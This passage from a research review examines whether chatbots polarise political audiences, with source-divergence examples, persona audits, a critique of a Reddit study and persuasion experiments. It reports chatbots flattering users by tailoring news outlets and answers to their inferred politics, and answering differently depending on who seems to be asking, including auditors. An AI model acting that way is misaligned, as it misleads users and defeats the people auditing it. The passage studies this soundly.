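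This sorting may not extend far beyond X. When Ipsos (2026) surveyed American adults in March, 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week, 5% Grok and 2% Perplexity. The market-research firm EMI Research Solutions found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the overall ranking of AI tools was consistent across political groups. Its survey is not strong evidence, but it gives no sign that Republicans and Democrats favour different chatbots.

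Grok's public answers also reach few people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. About 38% concerned politics. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts, so a retweet network would contain almost nothing that Grok wrote. About 77% of the users appeared only once. The sample probably missed other questions from some of them, but few seem to have relied on Grok heavily in public.

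An auditor also couldn't tell from most of Grok's answers which sources it had used. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and used a language model to classify Grok's replies. Only 30.4% of the replies named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### What a network of requests would measure

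A researcher could turn these requests into a network by linking each user to the person whose post they asked about. This network would resemble a mention network more than a retweet network, because asking for a fact-check is not an endorsement. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) collected 50 replies in which people used Grok to correct someone else's false claim. Other people tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post. Wack and Warren used a language model, which classed 24.4% of requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

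A request also does not show that the post was dubious. Of the questioned posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. The links in the network would therefore represent a mixture of doubt, ridicule and curiosity.

A segregation score for this network would also be hard to interpret. Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request fact-checks of posts by Republicans. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, 60% of each party's requests concern Republicans' posts and 40% concern Democrats' posts. If Republicans make 70% of the requests to Grok, 46% of those requests cross party lines and the E-I index is −0.08. If Democrats make 70% of the requests to Perplexity, 54% cross party lines and the index is 0.08. Grok's network would look more segregated even though both parties questioned the same mix of posts.

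Linking users to the bot they asked would be more informative, because it would show how far the parties prefer different bots and whether that preference grows. But it would cover only people willing to question a chatbot in public, and it wouldn't show whether the answers changed their minds.

### One set of sources, or one for each side?

Chatbots could make the news sources that left and right share more similar or more different. Source divergence would fall if chatbots sent everyone to the same few outlets. It would rise if they matched outlets to the user's politics, or if each party used a chatbot that favoured that party's outlets.

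In the earlier example with three outlets, suppose a quarter of each side's links now come from chatbots and the rest are divided as before.

| What the chatbots recommend | Left's links to A, B and C | Right's links to A, B and C | Source divergence (Jensen–Shannon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbots | 60%, 30%, 10% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.29 bits |
| Outlet B to everyone | 45%, 47.5%, 7.5% | 7.5%, 47.5%, 45% | 0.21 bits |
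| A to the left and C to the right | 70%, 22.5%, 7.5% | 7.5%, 22.5%, 70% | 0.42 bits |
| A mixture of the two | 54%, 38.5%, 7.5% | 7.5%, 38.5%, 54% | 0.29 bits |

In the last row, 16 of every 25 chatbot links lead to B and the other nine lead to the side's favourite outlet. The two effects cancel out, so an auditor would see no change in divergence even though chatbots supplied a quarter of the links.

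Chatbots probably supply far less than a quarter of shared links. If they supplied one in 100, the divergence would change by less than 0.01 bits, whether they sent everyone to B or each side to its favourite. What chatbots recommend is therefore better evidence than what people post.

### Evidence for a common set of sources

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 24,000 conversations from March to May 2025 on AI Search Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same question. The 12 models, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, could all search the web. About 9% of the 366,087 citations in the models' answers were to news sites, which Yang classified by their audience scores in DomainDemo.

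| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited site | Reuters (22.8%) | Indiatimes (4.3%) | BBC (3.2%) |
| Share going to the 20 most-cited sites | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Share going to left-leaning sites | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Share going to right-leaning sites | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Most of the remaining citations were to centrist sites. Models from the same company cited similar outlets, with cosine similarities from 0.82 to 0.99, while similarities between companies ranged from 0.11 to 0.58. A Democrat using OpenAI's models and a Republican using Perplexity's might therefore see quite different outlets, but both would see hardly any right-leaning ones.

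The data do not include the users' politics, so they can't show whether the models adapted to it. Most of the questions were not about politics. The scores are also doubtful for foreign outlets. The Spanish newspaper *El País* and the Russian site rbc.ru count as left-leaning because of which Americans share them, which may not reflect much about their place in Spanish or Russian politics. Some of the apparent leftward tilt could therefore come from the scoring.

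Yang also found that, in 1,534 comparisons, the political leaning of the cited news sites had no detectable effect on which answers people preferred. This suggests that companies may gain little by choosing outlets with a particular slant, although Yang could not test whether people preferred outlets from their own side.

Chatbots can also make the news that people read more similar without changing which sites they visit. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary tools built into the Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet browsers. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A language model rated the bias of the articles and summaries.

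On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received less biased summaries. Nearly 95% of neutral articles received neutral summaries. The tools also toned down 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger. If a Democrat and a Republican each read summaries of articles from their usual sites, they might see less partisan material than if they read the articles. Shared links would not reveal this, because both people could keep posting links to the same sites.

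However, the tools made 41.2% of pro-Republican articles more neutral, compared with 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. Edge moderated 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap between pro-Republican and anti-Republican articles may come from differences in how the original articles express partisan views. A summary tool could shift the political balance of what people read as well as making it less partisan.

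### Chatbots that favour opposite parties

Some of the evidence for separate sets of sources concerns differences between chatbots. In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok recommended the Republican 92% of the time and GPT recommended the Democrat 97% of the time.

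If Republicans mainly used Grok and Democrats mainly used ChatGPT, they could receive different advice and sources even if neither chatbot knew anything about its users. Grok's search results included posts on X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

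But few people would see these answers in practice. Convovo used the companies' developer interfaces, and the consumer apps declined to answer the same question, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (Lin, 2026). Even through the developer interfaces, both models refused more than a fifth of the time, and the 92% and 97% figures exclude these refusals. The test shows how the models behave when forced to choose, which is not how most people use them.

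### The persona audit

A single chatbot could also give each side different sources through sycophancy, the tendency to adapt its answers to the views it infers the user holds. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested whether sycophancy affects political conversations, including which news outlets a chatbot recommends.

The researchers created five personas: an extreme liberal, a mainstream liberal, a centrist, a mainstream conservative and an extreme conservative. Each persona had a confrontational, a curious and an affirming version, and the researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. The personas discussed immigration, elections and vaccines, arguing for their positions but never simply stating their ideology.

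DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, played all of the personas, with instructions to persuade the chatbot. It ended a conversation with one code word if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it judged that it never would. The main target was GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, and the researchers repeated the audit with Grok.

The table shows how Grok divided its recommendations among the personas. Each outlet's leaning comes from AllSides ratings. Each column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

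| Persona | Left outlets | Lean-left outlets | Centre outlets | Lean-right outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme liberal | 60% | 20% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Mainstream liberal | 21% | 43% | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| Centrist | 12% | 24% | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| Mainstream conservative | 4% | 8% | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Extreme conservative | 3% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 52% |

Grok gave 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal personas and 95% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservative ones. If it had ignored the personas' politics, each persona would have received about 20% of each type. Only 5% of the right-wing recommendations went to personas who weren't conservative, although Bisbee and colleagues describe Grok as recommending conservative outlets, particularly Fox News, to a wider range of personas than ChatGPT did.

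The table doesn't show the mix of outlets each persona received, because that also depends on how often Grok recommended each type. If it recommended all five types equally often, centrist outlets would make up 12% of the extreme liberal's list and 15% of the extreme conservative's, so the two lists would have little in common. If it recommended centrist outlets ten times as often as each other type, they would make up 57% and 63%, so both personas would receive mostly centrist outlets. An auditor would need the number of recommendations in each column to calculate source divergence.

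The chatbots adapted their recommendations on other subjects too. When Grok recommended books by Naomi Klein, a left-wing writer, it did so to the extreme liberal persona 98% of the time. ChatGPT recommended health-food restaurants to the extreme liberal about twice as often as it would have if it treated all five personas alike. Both chatbots seem to have drawn on stereotypes about what liberals and conservatives like.

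The chatbots adapted less on some factual questions. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to extreme conservative personas about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with more than 85% for centrist and liberal personas. But when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it answered "no" almost every time, whichever persona it had been talking to.

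Real users would probably see smaller differences than these personas did. Bisbee and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit because the personas expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people would. Few users, for example, spend a whole conversation trying to persuade a chatbot of their views on immigration before asking it what to read.

The researchers also examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with older ChatGPT models. When users chose more partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker", ChatGPT's wording tended to move in the same direction, by about a third as much. This is only weak evidence of sycophancy, since people also repeat each other's terms to keep a conversation clear. The researchers could not repeat the test of news outlets because too few conversations contained a sign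 of the user's politics, a request for recommendations and a named outlet. Conversations like those in the persona audit therefore seem rare, at least in this collection.

### How the presumed auditor affects the answers

If chatbots adapt to their users, they may also adapt to the researchers testing them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models standard political questionnaires, with and without a sentence about who was asking, and collected 30,990 responses.

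One part of the study used the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. For each question, the researchers checked whether a model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

| Description of the person asking | Questions with answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

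Telling the models that a university researcher was asking changed each model's figure by no more than five percentage points. When Törnberg and Schimmel gave no description and asked the models who was likely asking, 94% of the responses mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also said this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer about 75% of the time. These responses don't necessarily reveal how a model produces its answers, but they are consistent with the models answering an unidentified auditor as they would someone on the left.

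*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found something similar when it put partisan statements into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. Without these statements, ChatGPT's answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users. An auditor who questions a chatbot from a blank account may therefore learn roughly what it would tell a liberal, but not what it would tell a conservative.

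The size of the shift to the right is harder to interpret. The models started well to the left, so they had more room to move right. The wording may also have mattered, because a model could treat the prompt's opening, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as an instruction to answer from a conservative's perspective. The study used multiple-choice questions about policy, so it doesn't show that the models would have cited different news outlets.

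### What ChatGPT told real users

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from a Princeton University field audit, reported in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 people in five states put the same election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Each person asked the questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. The researchers never told ChatGPT the participants' politics. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale, without being given the memory setting.

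With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It told users how to vote in only two of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

These results are preliminary. The study also gave everyone the same questions, so it excluded differences that come from Democrats and Republicans asking about different things or wording their questions differently. People who argue with ChatGPT for an hour, as the personas did, might well receive more partisan recommendations. But if most answers are like those in the field audit, Democrats and Republicans would read slightly different accounts of much the same sources, and sharing data would not reveal the adaptation even if people posted every source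 ChatGPT gave them.

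## Have chatbots made political audiences more polarised?

No study so far gives good evidence that chatbots have made a political audience more polarised. The closest attempt compared Reddit comments before and after the launch of ChatGPT and reported that left and right moved apart, but its tables suggest that the result is a statistical artefact. Experiments have found that chatbots instructed by researchers to argue can change people's opinions and even bring opponents closer together, but these results are much weaker evidence about the chatbots people ordinarily use.

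### ChatGPT's launch and r/politics

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) looked for its effects on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit, using 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors. This study is the closest yet to a population-level audit of a chatbot, but it measures what people wrote, not whom they retweeted or which sites they linked to.

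The researchers scored each comment's political slant by its wording. They searched speeches in the 2021 Congressional Record for phrases that one party used more than the other. "Gun violence" counts as Democratic, for example, and "gas prices" as Republican. Scores run from −1 (liberal) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (conservative). The researchers classed commenters as liberal-leaning if their comments from 1 June to 1 December 2021 averaged below 0, and as conservative-leaning if above 0.

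The study uses a difference-in-differences design. It takes the change from the three months before ChatGPT's launch to the three months after, and subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier, which should remove any effect that recurs every winter. The result was −0.0030 for liberal-leaning authors and +0.0026 for conservative-leaning ones, so each side seemed to become more extreme.

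The shift is less than a tenth of the scores' standard deviation of 0.035. Wang and colleagues call it substantial because it could move a side's median comment into that side's most extreme 30%. But at least half of all comments score 0, so even a tiny change can move a comment past many others.

Wang and colleagues propose sycophancy as the explanation. Replies that seemed to have been written with a language model leaned towards the position of the post they answered. This would reinforce shared views between two liberals or two conservatives and soften disagreement between opponents, but they found that the reinforcement was stronger.

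### Which year moved?

The study's main table gives enough information to calculate each group's average slant in all four periods. The figures below show the difference from autumn 2021, and positive numbers mean a more conservative slant.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
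| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

When ChatGPT arrived, between the third and fourth rows, liberal-leaning authors moved by −0.0001 and conservative-leaning authors by −0.0003. Both changes are tiny, and they slightly narrowed the gap between the groups. A year earlier, both groups had moved 0.0029 towards the centre. The estimate for liberal-leaning authors is the difference between that group's two changes, −0.0001 − 0.0029 = −0.0030, so almost all of it comes from the change in the winter before ChatGPT existed.

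The subtraction would measure ChatGPT's effect correctly if both sides normally drift to the centre every winter and ChatGPT stopped this from happening in 2022. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is "a relative deviation from the baseline trend rather than an absolute divergence". But the groups may have moved in the comparison year for a reason unrelated to either the season or ChatGPT.

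### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to the average next time, because luck contributed to the first score.

Suppose a forum's authors have no political leaning. Each posts one comment with a partisan phrase in the autumn and another in the winter, and each phrase is equally likely to be Democratic or Republican. A Democratic phrase scores −0.1 and a Republican one 0.1. A researcher labels everyone who used a Democratic phrase in the autumn a liberal, so the "liberals" average −0.1 in the autumn. In the winter, half of them use a Republican phrase, so their average is 0. They seem to have become more moderate, although they still have no political leaning.

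A year later, the same "liberals" average 0 in both the autumn and the winter. If ChatGPT appeared between those two seasons, a difference-in-differences would subtract the earlier change of 0.1 from the later change of 0. The result, −0.1, would suggest that ChatGPT had made liberals more liberal.

The Reddit study has the same structure. Wang and colleagues classified authors by their comments from June to December 2021, a window that includes the comparison year's entire "before" period. The other three periods came after that window, and the table shows both groups closer to the centre in all three.

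Real authors have political leanings, so their scores would fall back only part of the way. But they could still fall a lot, because the slant measure is very noisy. Wang and colleagues checked it against seven machine-learning measures of political leaning, and even the one that agreed best accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in slant (a correlation of about 0.03). The slant measure also attributes far more comments to conservative-leaning authors (3.5 million) than to liberal-leaning ones (2.2 million), which is odd for a forum with a reputation for leaning left.

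### Moving the launch date

To test whether something other than ChatGPT could explain their result, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false launch dates, when ChatGPT should have had no effect. Regression to the mean would produce a different result for each date, depending on which period overlaps the months used to classify authors. The table is based on the assumption that these tests compared each period with the same months a year earlier, as the main analysis did.

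| Launch date used | Period that overlaps the classification months | Prediction from regression to the mean | Estimate for liberal-leaning authors | Estimate for conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (the real date) | Comparison year, before | Sides move apart | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |
| One year earlier | Test year, before | Sides move together | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
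| Six months earlier | Comparison year, after | Sides move together | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| Midterm elections, 8 November 2022 | Comparison year, before and after | Little change | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

The prediction is right in all four cases. The false dates in the second and third rows should give estimates near zero, but the estimates are about as large as the main result. Wang and colleagues interpret these two rows as evidence that r/politics was not already polarising before ChatGPT, but the method can't show that ChatGPT had an effect, because it finds effects this large when nothing has happened.

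The test with the date one year earlier also counts against a seasonal explanation. Its comparison year was presumably 2020–21, and in that winter liberal-leaning authors moved by −0.0003 and conservative-leaning ones by −0.0001. There was no drift to the centre that winter or in 2022–23. It occurred only in 2021–22, just as the classification period ended. (The winter of 2020–21 followed a presidential election and included the attack on the US Capitol, so it may not have been typical.)

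Regression to the mean would also explain why the effect appeared so quickly. In the study's weekly results, the two sides moved apart as soon as ChatGPT launched, with little sign of a trend beforehand. The classification period ended on 1 December 2021, almost exactly a year before the launch, so the comparison year's figures would have changed abruptly in the same calendar week as the launch.

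A sudden effect from ChatGPT is harder to believe. Suppose 5% of the comments in its first three months came from people using it. To move the average by 0.003, each of those comments would have to be 0.06 (1.7 standard deviations) more extreme than what its author would otherwise have written. Even 5% may be too high. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. Only 9% had used a chatbot for political information in the previous four weeks, even though ChatGPT had been available for more than a year and a half.

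This interpretation is based on the published tables, and only a new analysis of the comments could confirm it. The August 2026 version of the paper does not discuss the overlap. A simple check would be to classify authors using only their comments from June to August 2021, which fall outside all four periods. If the two sides still moved apart after ChatGPT's launch, regression to the mean could not be the reason.

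### Occasional and extreme authors

The study found the largest effects among less active authors, the bottom 90% by number of comments. Their estimates were −0.0082 for the liberal-leaning group and +0.0072 for the conservative-leaning one, about four times those for active authors. Wang and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, because other research suggests that occasional users are more likely to get help from a language model.

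But regression to the mean is also strongest in people with few comments, because an average of three comments depends more on luck than an average of 300. It should also be strong in authors with extreme scores. The third of each side with the most extreme slant did have the largest estimates (−0.0146 and +0.0112). In the ChatGPT year, the average slant of these extreme authors moved towards the centre by no more than 0.0004.

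The evidence that less active authors were using ChatGPT has a similar weakness. According to the study, their comments became about three words longer after the launch, but comment length hardly changed that winter. It had dropped by about three words the winter before, which could be another result of how the study chose its authors. To count as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning, an author had to use partisan phrases during the classification period, and long comments are more likely to contain them, so those authors' later comments would tend to be shorter.

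### Which comments came from a language model?

Wang and colleagues could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they relied partly on a 2019 OpenAI detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text.

The median comment in the study scored 0.165, meaning the detector rated most comments as more likely to be artificial than human, even though three of the four periods came before ChatGPT's launch. The one comment known to contain ChatGPT's words, because its author said so, scored 0.13, barely lower than the median. A second measure, which rates how predictable the wording is, did better, with this comment scoring well below the average.

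To analyse replies, Wang and colleagues labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores "LLM-assisted" (LLM means large language model). They would have labelled 30% of comments this way even if nobody had used a language model. They argue that random errors should average out over millions of comments, and they report similar results with other cutoffs. But the errors may not be random, because the comments with low scores were also longer.

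The apparent sycophancy could be an effect of reply length. A reply in a discussion of gun violence will probably use the phrase "gun violence", which counts as liberal whatever the reply argues. A longer reply has more room for such phrases, so it will tend to match the slant of the discussion more closely. Comparing replies of equal length would show whether the pattern has anything to do with language models.

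### The fall in hostility

Wang and colleagues also found that comments became less hostile after ChatGPT's launch. They measured hostility by how close a comment's words were in meaning to the word "hate". This measure fell by 0.0039 for liberal-leaning commenters and 0.0043 for conservative-leaning ones, or about 3% to 4% of a standard deviation.

Hostility hardly changed in the comparison year, so that year did not produce this result and the objection about slant does not apply. But the months before the launch included the 2022 midterm campaign, and neither the months after it nor the comparison year had such a campaign. People may have calmed down once the voting was over. The paper reports false-date tests for slant but none for hostility, so this explanation remains a serious possibility.

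The drop was larger among active authors, who showed little sign of using ChatGPT, and it also appeared in comments that the researchers classed as human. They suggest that polite chatbot comments changed the tone of the whole forum, but the end of an election campaign would also have affected everyone. Wang and colleagues also point out that politer comments don't show that people had come to like their opponents more.

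### Chatbots that argue back

Experiments avoid most of these difficulties because they assign people to chatbots at random. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two experiments with a total of 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then argued against them on the issue where their views were most extreme. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged their views and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters instead.

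Across the two experiments combined, people who met either kind of opposition ended up with views a little under 0.3 standard deviations less extreme than those of the control group. In the first experiment alone, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to opinions, but it affected how warmly people felt towards those who disagreed with them on the issue. People who talked to the version that listened felt 0.23 standard deviations warmer than the control group, and 0.55 standard deviations warmer than people who talked to the blunt version. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have moderated people's opinions while making them colder towards opponents. All measurements were taken straight after the conversation, so they don't show how long the effects lasted.

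Regression to the mean probably occurred here as well, since each participant discussed the issue they had answered most extremely. Across all groups, including the control group, views moved towards the middle by an average of 0.55 points on the 11-point scale in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. The effect sizes imply that the chatbot's arguments shifted views by only about 0.3 points. Without a control group, the researchers would have greatly overestimated the chatbot's effect.

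*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether such effects last. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans had a six-minute conversation about US support for Ukraine. OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to persuade half of them to accept the middle option, keeping support at its current level. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' average positions shrank by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points on a seven-point scale, though most people didn't change their answer. A month later, a survey disguised as an unrelated study still found a statistically significant reduction in how far people were from the middle.

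The conversations did not make participants feel warmer towards people with very different opinions, although participants reported understanding those people better. A chatbot can therefore reduce ideological polarisation without reducing affective polarisation.

Walter's second experiment, on immigration, suggests that the conversation itself may not have mattered much. People who read a list of arguments moved towards the middle at least as much as people who discussed the same arguments with GPT-4o or with another person. However, the experiment had no control group without persuasion, and Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint. People at either end of the scale could only move inwards, so careless or changeable answers alone would have produced some apparent moderation.

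### Why a chatbot built to disagree is a poor guide

These experiments show that chatbots can reduce polarisation when designed to. A company's ordinary chatbot has no instruction to find its user's most extreme opinion and argue against it. It might agree with the user or give a neutral summary. The sycophancy described in the previous section would, if anything, push the user in the opposite direction from Hruschka and Appel's chatbots.

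A chatbot that agrees with people does not necessarily have an equal and opposite effect. Walter's control group used a chatbot instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, but the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a more direct test, which used a chatbot to try to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the chatbot could make them more confident.

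This is some reason to doubt that a sycophantic chatbot quickly makes its users more extreme. People with strong views may already have heard most of the arguments for their own side. But a few minutes of agreement in a survey is a poor test of how months of agreement from a trusted chatbot would affect someone.

Participants in these experiments also had to talk about politics. Real users choose their own subjects and can stop whenever they like, so even a very persuasive chatbot could have much less influence on them.

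### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot changes people's political views when it works arguments into ordinary conversations. They built their own chatbot service, using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, from August 2026, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some participants also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

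| | Shift in opinion | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, partly because basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it is relevant to many everyday topics, such as jobs, personal finances and AI. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but only a third of the treated group had encountered basic income after five weeks. They then added economic news stories and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned it.

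Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, it was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot made its case briefly, at most once in a relevant session, while the open one spent a whole conversation on it.

The same caution applies to other large effects from survey experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. That ranking applies once a persuasive conversation has started, and the field experiment suggests that few such conversations happen unprompted.

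Velez and colleagues studied persuasion, not polarisation, but their result suggests how large an effect on polarisation might be. Their covert chatbot argued against the views of supporters and opponents alike. If it had moved both groups by 0.034 standard deviations, the gap between them would have shrunk by about 0.07. A chatbot that reinforced people's views equally well would have widened the gap by the same amount, which is far too small to detect in an audit of public sharing. A company willing to push its views openly could have a much larger effect, though people would be more likely to notice and object. The effect might also build up over years of use, but weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear sign that it was growing.

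### Do ordinary chatbots moderate opinion?

Some people think that commercial chatbots may reduce polarisation. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026), the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch reported that the most widely used chatbots all nudged people away from the most extreme positions, although they differed in other ways. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* suggests this may be because chatbots rely heavily on sources such as Wikipedia and so tend to repeat something close to the political consensus.

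This analysis used simulated people. According to the news site Hvylya, each chatbot talked with them about 61 topics from a large American survey. Half had political personas based on real Americans' beliefs, and the other half came with no information about their politics. Burn-Murdoch matched the simulated users to chatbots using polling data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer. On average, the simulated partisans moved away from extreme beliefs, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

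The commentary site UnHerd called the analysis "at best, questionable". The analysis's main weakness is that a simulated partisan may be much easier to persuade than a real one. A language model playing a hardliner has no friends on the same side or years of commitment to the cause, and it may drift back towards its usual answers as the conversation goes on. Personas that start at the end of a scale can also only move towards the middle. The analysis is reasonable evidence that chatbots' answers are more moderate than hardliners' views, but it is not evidence that hardliners change their minds after reading them.

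A study of ordinary use also has to compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use, which for many is web search. The UK AI Security Institute's study made that comparison. Participants researched two randomly chosen political topics, and the researchers measured their knowledge before and after, with two other topics as controls. Chatbots increased political knowledge about as much as internet search did. If the two also affect opinions similarly, replacing search with chatbots would hardly change polarisation, but a similar gain in knowledge doesn't guarantee a similar effect on opinions.

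The experiment by Velez and colleagues came close to testing an ordinary chatbot, since most participants used an unmodified one for weeks. But because every group had a chatbot, it can measure only the added effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments, not whether using a chatbot at all moved Democrats and Republicans closer together or further apart.

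## What audit could detect the effect, and can outsiders get the data?

The most convincing audit would be an experiment run by the platform, with a holdout group, a record of what people see and surveys of their attitudes. Outsiders can't do this for a whole platform, but they can run smaller versions with browser extensions. European law entitles them to more data than they could get a few years ago, although some of the main obligations on X and ChatGPT don't take effect until January 2027.

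### A holdout with surveys

The design has five steps:

1. The platform picks users at random and keeps them on a chronological feed, or on the old recommender if the audit concerns an update.
2. It records every post that appears on the screens of people in the holdout and of a comparison group with the recommender.
3. Researchers follow both groups' retweets and shared links, using party labels and site ratings that they fixed beforehand.
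4. They survey both groups before the experiment, at the end and some months later, asking about political issues and feelings towards each party.
5. Before seeing any results, they publish the outcomes they will test and how they will calculate them.

The holdout should include new users, assigned on the day they join. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in opinions when people stopped using X's recommender, perhaps because they still followed accounts it had shown them. A holdout of only long-standing users could miss such lasting influence.

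Choosing the outcome measures in advance matters because the same feed can look better or worse depending on the measure. Duskin and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which Twitter's recommender lowered the proportion of mildly abusive posts that people saw but raised the total number. Researchers who chose their measure after seeing the data could have reported either result.

Whole-network measures such as modularity can't give each group its own segregation score, because people in the two groups retweet each other and so belong to the same network. Researchers could instead count each participant's same-party and cross-party retweets and compare the group averages. They should include people with no retweets, because otherwise a feed that discourages posting would change who is in the comparison.

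The surveys determine how large the experiment must be. Each group needs about 2 × (2.8/*d*)² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. That is about 1,100 people per group for a difference of 0.12, the smallest effect that the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could rule out. It is about 21,500 for 0.027, the effect Stray and colleagues found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. If people's answers before and after the experiment have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the 21,500 to about 7,700.

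Detecting ideological polarisation takes more people, because the audit must test whether the feed affected left and right differently. If each side makes up half the sample, the difference between the two sides' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting that difference therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

### When friends are in different groups

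People in the holdout still read posts by friends who use the recommender. If those friends learn from using it that angry posts do well, and write more of them, people in the holdout will see angrier posts too.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a recommender raises dislike of the other party by 4 points through a person's own feed and by up to 2 more through friends, depending on how many of them use it. Without the recommender, dislike would be 6 points lower. An audit could withhold the recommender from a small group of individuals (a holdout), or it could assign whole clusters of connected users, giving the recommender to half of the clusters. The table assumes that 80% of people's friends are in their own cluster.

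| Design | Friends with the recommender, main group | Friends with the recommender, holdout | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of individuals held out | 99% | 99% | 4.0 points |
| Half of all clusters held out | 90% | 10% | 5.6 points |
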